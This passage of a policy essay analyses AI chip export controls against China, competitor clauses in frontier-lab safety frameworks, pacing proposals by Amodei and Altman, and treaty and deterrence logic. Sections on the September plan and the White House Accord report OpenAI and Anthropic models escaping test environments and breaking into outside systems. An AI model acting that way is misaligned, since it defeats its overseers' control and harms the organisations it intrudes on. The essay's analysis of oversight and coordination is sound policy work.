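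RealClearWire (2025) quotes the research firm Yole as saying that China had been "accelerating the development of an independent ecosystem" since the start of what Yole called the semiconductor trade war. China then had 21% of the world's capacity for making chips to order, second only to Taiwan, and Yole expected its share to reach 30% by 2030. These figures include chips for cars and household appliances, so they are a poor guide to China's output of AI chips.

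The controls probably had their greatest effect on Chinese companies. The Chinese government had wanted them to buy domestic chips for years, but an internet company competing for customers had little reason to choose an inferior product. Once these companies could no longer count on Nvidia, they had reason to use a Chinese supplier as insurance. Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, gained customers that subsidies alone might not have brought them.

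Chinese companies' best-known response to the controls came in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on older equipment. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes this as a costly and inefficient way around the controls, with a reportedly low share of usable chips. The chip showed that the companies were determined and that the controls on equipment were making their work much harder.

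The controls may therefore have increased China's effort while reducing what it achieved. The Hudson Institute reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and could be 17 times more powerful by 2027. It attributes a significant part of this gap to the controls. Huawei's newest chip still performs worse than a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The institute favours controls, but its comparison uses public data and agrees with Epoch AI's view of Huawei's weaknesses.

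Washington's decision to allow H200 sales partly tested whether easing export controls could reverse their effect on China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing limited imports, even though exporters thought there was demand for millions of chips. If fear of American restrictions had been the main reason for the drive, Beijing might have relaxed when the restrictions eased. Whether Beijing had stopped trusting American suppliers or had never meant to rely on them for long, lifting the controls now would do little to end that drive.

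On balance, the controls did not create China's ambition, but they probably made companies take it more seriously and helped to justify more spending. They could have had both effects even if Beijing already knew that AI was important.

### Jensen Huang's argument and the reply

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, made the best-known case for selling chips to China. He argued that tighter controls speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, while continued sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which gives Washington leverage. He also argued that recursive self-improvement is just another step in the normal development of AI, so there is no short period in which a lead would be decisive. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

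Nvidia stood to gain from these sales, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits, especially the part about self-improvement. ICLE considers timelines the central question in the policy debate. If a lead over the next two or three years will decide the contest, it makes sense to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035 in exchange for that lead, but if AI spreads gradually for decades, the state of that industry in 2035 matters more.

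Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the claim about self-reliance. Suppose Huang is entirely right, so that Chinese output grows slowly if America sells and quickly if it doesn't. The gap in 2030 would then be 5x under either policy, but strict enforcement would still have produced a gap of 12x instead of 7x in 2027. On these figures, strict controls would be counterproductive only if they pushed Chinese production beyond Rhodium's optimistic case, or if the effects after 2030 mattered more than the earlier gain. The comparison leaves out lost sales and the risk of retaliation.

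The claim about leverage is weaker. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply. A rival that understands this will limit its dependence, as Beijing does with its import licences. Huang's strategy would work best against a rival that had not considered the danger of relying on American chips, but China had been planning to reduce that reliance since 2014.

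Huang resigned in November at the request of Nvidia's board, according to Rhodium. CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang* calls him the former chief executive and links to an interview in which he says he is willing to return. Nvidia's new management has created a board committee on national security and export controls. The argument for selling has lost its most influential advocate, but others in the technology industry still make it.

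### Controls on models

Governments can also restrict the finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The government never enforced the requirement, and the November 2026 rule removed it. Companies that develop closed models have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights anyway, so the requirement mainly duplicated what they were already doing.

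Access to a hosted model is easier to restrict, and just as easy to restore, because the developer runs the model. Restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026 were brief.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but would still let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future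 of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

American analysts can use this draft to infer how Beijing sees the stakes, just as Chinese officials use the American rules to infer Washington's view. Beijing included agents and computing clusters, which shows that it considers them valuable enough to track. Its decision to leave hosted access and published models alone shows that it still wants foreigners to use Chinese AI. A government that expected its best model to bring decisive power would probably not make those exceptions. But registration would let officials learn which technologies companies are exporting, and they could tighten the list later if their view of the stakes changed.

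The draft may also be a response to American policy. If so, it partly reflects what Beijing believes about the United States, and American officials would be wrong to treat all of it as evidence that China is becoming convinced of AGI.

### How the design should depend on what the rival understands

A rival that understands the value of compute will look for the nearest uncontrolled substitute, so controls on it should cover buying, renting and manufacturing from the start. The United States restricted sales in 2022 but left rentals open for four more years. Controls are harder to design for a rival that does not yet understand the value of compute. A narrow rule reveals which item matters, while a broad one hides it among others but harms more industries and gives more officials a reason to retaliate.

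American policy began with the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that the controls have since expanded to cover whole supply chains, including biotechnology and green technology. Such broad controls are hard to justify, whether or not rivals already understand the stakes of frontier AI. Restricting green technology does little to slow an AI developer, and it gives a wider range of Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers.

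Advance warning lets an informed buyer stockpile, so a rule aimed at informed buyers should take effect quickly. The November rule took effect within days of its release, although existing data centres got 90 days and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. With an uninformed rival, stockpiling is less of a worry than the announcement itself. The AI Diffusion Rule had the worst combination of effects. It showed the world how much Washington valued chips and model weights, but it took nothing away from China because nobody enforced it.

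**Stated reasons.** If the rival already understands the stakes of AGI, the government loses little by being candid, and it may gain the support of allies and exporters who bear the cost. It can also explain its fear of losing control of AI, which might later help with an agreement. If the rival does not understand the stakes, a government would rather give a familiar military reason and not mention AGI. Since *Qiushi*'s November article, though, an American agency would hide very little by avoiding the subject.

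Cold War controls are the closest precedent for restricting a rival that knows what it wants. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian company supplied the equipment that controlled the machines. Japan and Norway both belonged to COCOM. The Soviet navy already knew that quiet submarines were useful without learning it from a control list, but it needed a willing seller to get the machines.

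The same weakness affects chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that officials can't track AI chips at scale, that buyers can use subsidiaries and intermediaries, and that allies have usually been less strict than the United States. Wilse-Samson points out another difference from the Cold War. The Soviet economy was largely separate, while Chinese supply chains are closely tied to American industry. This gives smugglers more ordinary trade to hide in and makes strict enforcement more expensive for American companies.

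Washington has become stricter since November. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist. Rhodium reports that the listing had been stalled for months. Earlier in the year, Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Because the department has to both promote and police sales, it may do neither consistently.

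Enforcing an existing export control is useful whether or not the rival understands the stakes of frontier AI. Enforcement reduces the rival's supply and reveals less than a new rule would, because the rival already knows about the existing one. If officials are unsure what Beijing believes, they should generally enforce the controls they have before adding more.

Controls on chips lose force as the rival's own production improves, so a government should review them regularly. A fixed end date is risky because a rival that understands the stakes can save its money and plan around it. The date may also lead a rival that doesn't yet understand the stakes to wonder why the government cares so much about the years before it. For example, a control due to lapse in 2030 would suggest that Washington expected the contest to be settled by then.

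Offering to lift a control if a rival meets certain conditions avoids both problems, but only if the rival understands enough to want the chips and to see why the conditions matter. Washington could, for example, offer to ease limits on rented compute if Chinese developers let inspectors check what they were training. Beijing would have to believe that the offer was genuine. Since December 2025 the United States has approved H200 sales, restricted rentals and then blacklisted a supplier, so Beijing has some reason to doubt that any American promise about chips would last.

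## Safeguards and speed limits among competing companies

American AI companies know more about how their rivals view AI than Washington knows about how Beijing does. Each knows that the others consider advanced AI enormously valuable, because they say so to customers, recruits and investors. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reported, and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that adopts a safeguard therefore reveals nothing new to its competitors about AI's value, so attention hazard, which complicates chip controls, hardly arises.

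A company that spends an extra month on testing doesn't know whether its competitors will do the same or use the month to overtake it. In models of a race, this is a question of trust, meaning how likely the other side is to stop if it sees you stop. Public statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, since every company gains from looking careful.

### Clauses about less careful competitors

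The leading developers publish *safety frameworks*, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then require. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. All three have included a passage about what they might do if a competitor were less careful.

These passages rest on *marginal risk*, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose a competitor releases a model that will help anyone attack a power grid. A second company's strict safeguards now prevent fewer attacks, because criminals can use the competitor's model instead, but the safeguards still cost it sales. Relaxing them is reasonable for one company considered alone. But if five companies do this and each adds a twentieth to the risk, together they raise it by a quarter.

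| Framework | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | That it is making the change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's |
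| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The clause names nobody; the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer took the main safety decisions | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No single event; adoption "may depend" on whether others adopt similar measures | The clause names nobody; internal councils review safety plans | Nothing specific to a relaxation |

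OpenAI's clause is the strictest. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done what OpenAI suspects, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's older clause could apply on the basis of a forecast, before the competitor had done anything. It set no minimum for the weaker safeguards, though Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest. It describes the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't specify how many other companies would have to adopt them.

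Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This means the company's position in the race now helps determine when it must be careful, and it would not have to delay if its leaders wrongly believed it was behind.

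OpenAI's clause may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. New monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing its models needed. A competitor that skipped such monitoring could run roughly a fifth more AI for the same money, the kind of advantage that tempts a company to use a competitor clause.

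### How two careful companies could misread each other

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, each use five safeguards on a model that can write cyberattacks. Outsiders can see three of them, such as refusals and identity checks. The other two are monitoring systems, which the companies hide because attackers who knew how they worked could evade them more easily. Each company has a clause like OpenAI's that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful, as long as it keeps at least one more than the competitor has.

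B studies A's new model, finds three safeguards and concludes that A has broken with the usual standard. B drops to four, one more than it can see at A. It announces the change, as its clause requires, but does not describe the two safeguards it keeps hidden. A can see only two of B's four, so it drops to three. The process then continues:

| Company deciding | Competitor's real safeguards | Safeguards it can see | Safeguards it keeps |
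|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, the company making the decision believes it is the more careful of the two, and neither company ever wants weaker safeguards than the other.

The outcome depends on how many of its competitor's safeguards each company fails to see and how many more than its competitor it must keep. If one safeguard were hidden instead of two, B would see four at A and keep all five of its own, so the decline would not start. A requirement to be "more protective" thus prevents a decline only if the required margin is at least as large as the number of safeguards missed. If a clause let companies match what they saw, as Google DeepMind's wording might, even one hidden safeguard would start the decline.

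Disclosure can stop it too. If B had to show A all four of its remaining safeguards, A would see that it needed to keep five. OpenAI's clause requires this kind of evidence from the company that relaxes. But the example begins with B's mistake about A, which had not relaxed anything and so had no duty to disclose. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first would help if it led B to contact A before acting, but it would help less if A refused to describe its monitoring to a competitor.

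A clause that a forecast can trigger is even more dangerous. If each company hears that the other is about to release an unsafe model, both may prepare weaker safeguards, and each will then see the other's preparations as evidence that its fear was correct.

### Embedded evaluators and the September plan

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a way to make such mistakes less likely. He wanted to slow down because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors and because OpenAI's models had escaped. Those models had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from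 their failures, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
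2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators matter most for what companies believe about each other. Bank regulators similarly sometimes place supervisors inside a bank, because a visitor sees only what the staff have prepared. In the example above, an evaluator inside each company could have confirmed that the hidden safeguards existed without revealing how they worked.

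Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and had begun working with evaluators by November. But its competitors benefit first, because they can be surer that Anthropic is keeping its word. Anthropic learns nothing about them until they admit evaluators too. The coordination in the second step is also legally awkward, as Amodei acknowledges, and some of it will need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, whatever the motive.

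### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was still its chief executive. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

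- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The clause about breaking into systems reflected recent experience. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

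The accord does more for safety inside each company than for trust between companies. Auditors report to the company's own board, so competitors may never learn what they found. The accord sets no speed limit or penalty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Its most useful provision for competitors may be the promise to meet regularly to set standards, because a company that suspects another of cutting corners will at least be able to ask about it there.

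Amodei told reporters that the pledge was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Musk's signature matters mainly because it commits his company to the same promises as OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't show whether he would accept a delay. Each of the six signatories could have signed without expecting any of the others to slow down.

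### OpenAI's pauses and Altman's proposal

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are better evidence than its signature. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the escape of its models in July and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press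 that the new version had become more persistent and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Competitors could interpret these pauses in different ways. OpenAI says they had a real commercial cost, and a company that repeatedly gives up time is more credible than one that only promises to. But the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they show that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong and are weaker evidence that it would stop beforehand. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service. A suspicious competitor might conclude that OpenAI had to slow down anyway and was presenting this as caution. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

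On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the original's two principles: that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and "as human capabilities grow".

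Altman and Brockman want shared standards partly so that a more cautious company does not fall behind, which suggests they also see rivals' conduct as the main obstacle. Their proposal is less detailed than Amodei's and does not mention a role for government, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026). Without a government or another referee, each company would have to judge for itself whether the others were staying below the limit.

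Measurement is a further problem. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores indicating better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would find their scores hard to compare and that the measure misses some of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's own figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. Two companies could therefore report honest scores and still suspect each other of cheating. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but fair to the current proposal, because nobody could yet tell when a company had reached a limit.

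### The November principles and Anthropic's own delays

Amodei's November essay asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more broadly. He wants this federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains with approval that obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for negligence. A legal minimum would remove much of the guesswork, since a company would only have to trust that the law would be enforced against its American competitors, whatever their intentions.

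Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In his essay, Amodei also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the reasons quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an incident.

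A 14-day wait costs less than 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their work 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose about five days. In general, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/k) days,

where k is how many times faster the new model makes the work. The table assumes three new frontier models a year.

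| Wait for each model | Days lost per year if k = 1.5 | Days lost per year if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 28 |
| 60 days | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | 90 | 180 |

The speed limit slows companies most when each model greatly accelerates the next, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous. This is a good feature of the rule, but it means companies will be most tempted to break a voluntary version just when it matters. These speeds are invented. A company's own estimate of k would be valuable to its competitors and regulators.

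The delay to pretraining is the larger sacrifice. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is more than two-thirds of a two-month lead over an American competitor, but only about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic therefore risked more against OpenAI and Google than against DeepSeek. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. They may have been reacting to other news, or expecting the delay to help sell Anthropic's models to nervous customers.

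Amodei hopes that competitors will follow voluntarily, which he calls a *race to the top*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This could plausibly work for practices that recruits notice and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to make a competitor give up six weeks. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate.

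### Whether the leader gains by slowing the others

A company that is ahead could call for a slowdown to stay ahead. A Fudan University analysis that predates Amodei's September essay describes Anthropic's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as building a "safety narrative" that reinforces its market position. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

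Whether the leader gains depends on the type of limit. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B.

If A alone delays by six weeks, it may win some goodwill, but it loses half its lead over B. The objection is therefore weak when applied to Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

If a law makes every company wait 90 days before using each new model, company A, which is about three months ahead of company B, will start and finish its wait about three months earlier. Both companies are delayed equally, so A keeps its lead. Small companies may also find it harder to bear the cost of complying. The objection is much stronger here, and Anthropic would benefit from such a law whenever it was ahead.

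If the companies agree to cap how capable any model may be, as Altman and Brockman propose, the leading company, A, reaches the cap first and has to wait while its rival, B, catches up. A would lose from this rule unless it could persuade the others to raise the cap just as B reached it.

A rule can be sound even if the company supporting it stands to benefit. A 90-day wait would reduce the danger from self-improvement by the same amount whether Anthropic was first or fourth. The leading company's interest in the rule is still a good reason to have someone else choose the length of the wait and the tests. That interest also gives competitors a reason to doubt the leader's sincerity, which makes voluntary coordination harder even when the leader is sincere. Anthropic's willingness to delay to its own disadvantage should reduce the suspicion somewhat.

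### How long a delay the lead over China can pay for

The most common objection to all these limits is that China would ignore them. In August, Sacks argued that an AI regulator would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against a country that would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). Some American advocates of pacing share this fear but conclude that the United States can slow down only if it slows China too.

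Simple arithmetic shows when they are right. Measure the American lead, L, in months of progress at the normal speed. Let the United States slow to a fraction s of that speed, while China continues at a fraction r. The lead then shrinks by r − s months every month, so it lasts

T = L / (r − s) months,

and the extra time that Americans have gained by then is (1 − s) × T. The table uses Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months for the lead, with the United States moving at half speed.

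| American lead | China's speed | Months until the lead is gone | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Normal | 12 | 6 months |
| 6 months | Three-quarters | 24 | 12 months |
| 12 months | Normal | 24 | 12 months |
| 12 months | Three-quarters | 48 | 24 months |

If China continues at normal speed, the extra time equals the American lead, whether Americans stop completely or slow down gradually. A six-month lead allows six months of delay, or three if Washington keeps half the lead in reserve.

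Anthropic's six-week delay therefore wouldn't use up the lead over China, even if nothing slows China down. The proposed law wouldn't either, for a while. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait would shrink the lead by about three months a year and use up a six-month lead in two years. If each new model makes research three times as fast, the same lead would last only one year. But the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up a lead of 12 months or more. On his own figures, that longer delay requires either slowing China or accepting that it may catch up.

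Amodei answers the objection by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz says he backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Stricter controls would widen the compute gap, but Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite that gap. Nobody can therefore say whether the controls would slow China to three-quarters speed or barely affect its models for several years.

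The arithmetic probably overstates, in one respect, how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. Many Chinese developers use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and some train on the outputs of American models. If the Americans slow down, these developers will have less to copy and will slow down too. But a follower might catch up before it runs out of work to copy, and slow down only then.

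Theft of model weights could erase the American lead in a day, however fast Americans work. If a theft would erase an American company's nine-month lead, a six-week delay for security saves as much time as it uses, on average, if it cuts the chance of that theft by about 15 percentage points. Anthropic spent part of its delay on security, so the delay may protect more of the lead than it uses.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI may develop, considers even a 12-month lead far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that Amodei seems to assume a domestic slowdown could achieve it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If talks failed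 and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland's plan commits the United States to a pause before it knows what Beijing will do, but limits the loss because the pause can end while some of the lead remains. The shorter limits in Amodei's proposed law depend less on reading China correctly. Chinese leaders have little reason to exploit a 90-day wait unless they think a few months will decide the contest, and even then, for a year or two, the wait would use up only part of the current lead. Chinese leaders would find a pause harder to interpret if it came with new chip controls, since the pause suggests that Americans fear the technology and the controls suggest that they want to win with it.

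## Agreements between rival states

The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, and perhaps more easily if Chinese leaders have not yet grasped what the chips could do. But a treaty requires each government to believe that frontier AI is dangerous and to know that the other believes it too, because even a government that fears the technology will usually race to develop it if it expects its rival to do so.

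### Common knowledge of the danger

A fact is *common knowledge* between two parties if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Suppose that scientists in Washington and Beijing each write a secret report concluding that nobody could control a superintelligence. Both governments believe the danger is real, but each assumes that the other sees only the benefits, so both keep building. Then American spies steal the Chinese report. Washington now knows that Beijing is afraid, but Beijing doesn't know that Washington is too, so it still expects the Americans to race and keeps building. Washington can predict this, so it also keeps building. Finally, delegations from both countries read the two reports aloud in the same room. They learn nothing new about AI, but each side can now expect the other to want to stop.

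### Why informed rivals might hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that Americans make when they argue for a race, and try to show that the same assumptions defeat the argument:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
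3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the Americans finished.
4. Only extremely fast progress could give one state such an advantage, and fast progress makes it more likely that the state will lose control.
5. Even if the state kept control, the few people running the system would have overwhelming power over their own country.
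6. Informed states would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to.

The second assumption matters most for judging a rival's awareness. If China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, it would not attack an American project, but the United States would have no reason to hurry because it would have no rival to beat. Secrecy does not help much. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

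The third step is the least certain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader, but the players did not face the real consequences of war. The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could probably keep up if progress is gradual, which would weaken both the case for racing and the case against it.

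The paper calls the resulting situation a *trust dilemma*. Each state does best if both hold back, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. The first state's payoffs are:

| First state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

These are the paper's numbers, arranged to match its explanation. Its printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

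If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. A state that thinks a race would be worse needs less confidence that its rival will hold back.

A state may fear the technology and still build it, as another of the paper's examples shows. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% could persuade it to hold back.

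*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker premises. Rendall and colleagues assume only that governments might fear that superintelligence would bring dominance, not that it would. They see three dangers in a race. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The second is war. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack because it feared that power was about to shift permanently. The third is loss of control, because competitors would have less time for safety research and less reason to share it. The paper concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race.

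Loss of control, the third danger, gives the clearest reason for restraint because it is the only one that also threatens the winner. A government that feared being overtaken, or attacked by a stronger rival, could reasonably decide to move faster. Rendall and colleagues also see one benefit in ignorance, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, though they are just as unlikely to sign a treaty about it.

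### Whether ambition spreads faster than fear

Both papers rely on officials learning about the danger of AI as well as its advantages, but officials may well learn about the advantages first. Every stronger model shows what AI can do for a company or an army, while evidence of the danger comes mostly from forecasts and laboratory tests, and occasionally from accidents. The advantages are also easier to pursue, because a government can invest in AI on its own but needs its rivals' help to remove a danger that any of them could cause.

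The two presidents fit this pattern of believing that AI is strategically important before believing that it is dangerous. Xi called AI a strategic lever in 2018, eight years before *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and by the time of their September summit he had "repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could pose a threat to humanity", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Two leaders do not establish a rule, and some American companies held both beliefs from the start. But if the pattern is common, there will be a period in which a government wants to win and sees no reason to negotiate, and warnings about superintelligence could start that period as easily as end it.

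A serious accident might make rivals recognize the stakes sooner, as the escape of OpenAI's models seems to have done for some Party writers. But it could mislead a government into thinking that its rival was careless and that its own engineers would do better. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in making AI obey could make states complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about nuclear weapons.

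### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls mutual assured AI malfunction. The paper claims that a rival's project endangers a state whether it succeeds or fails, because a rival that loses control of its AI puts everyone at risk, and one that keeps control can dominate the others. It compares the mutual threat to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War and holds that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

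This kind of deterrence requires a lot of mutual understanding. The state making the threat has to notice the project and distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial model. The other state has to know what would provoke sabotage and believe that the threat is real. If sabotage happens, that state must recognise it as a limited attempt to stop one project rather than the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution.

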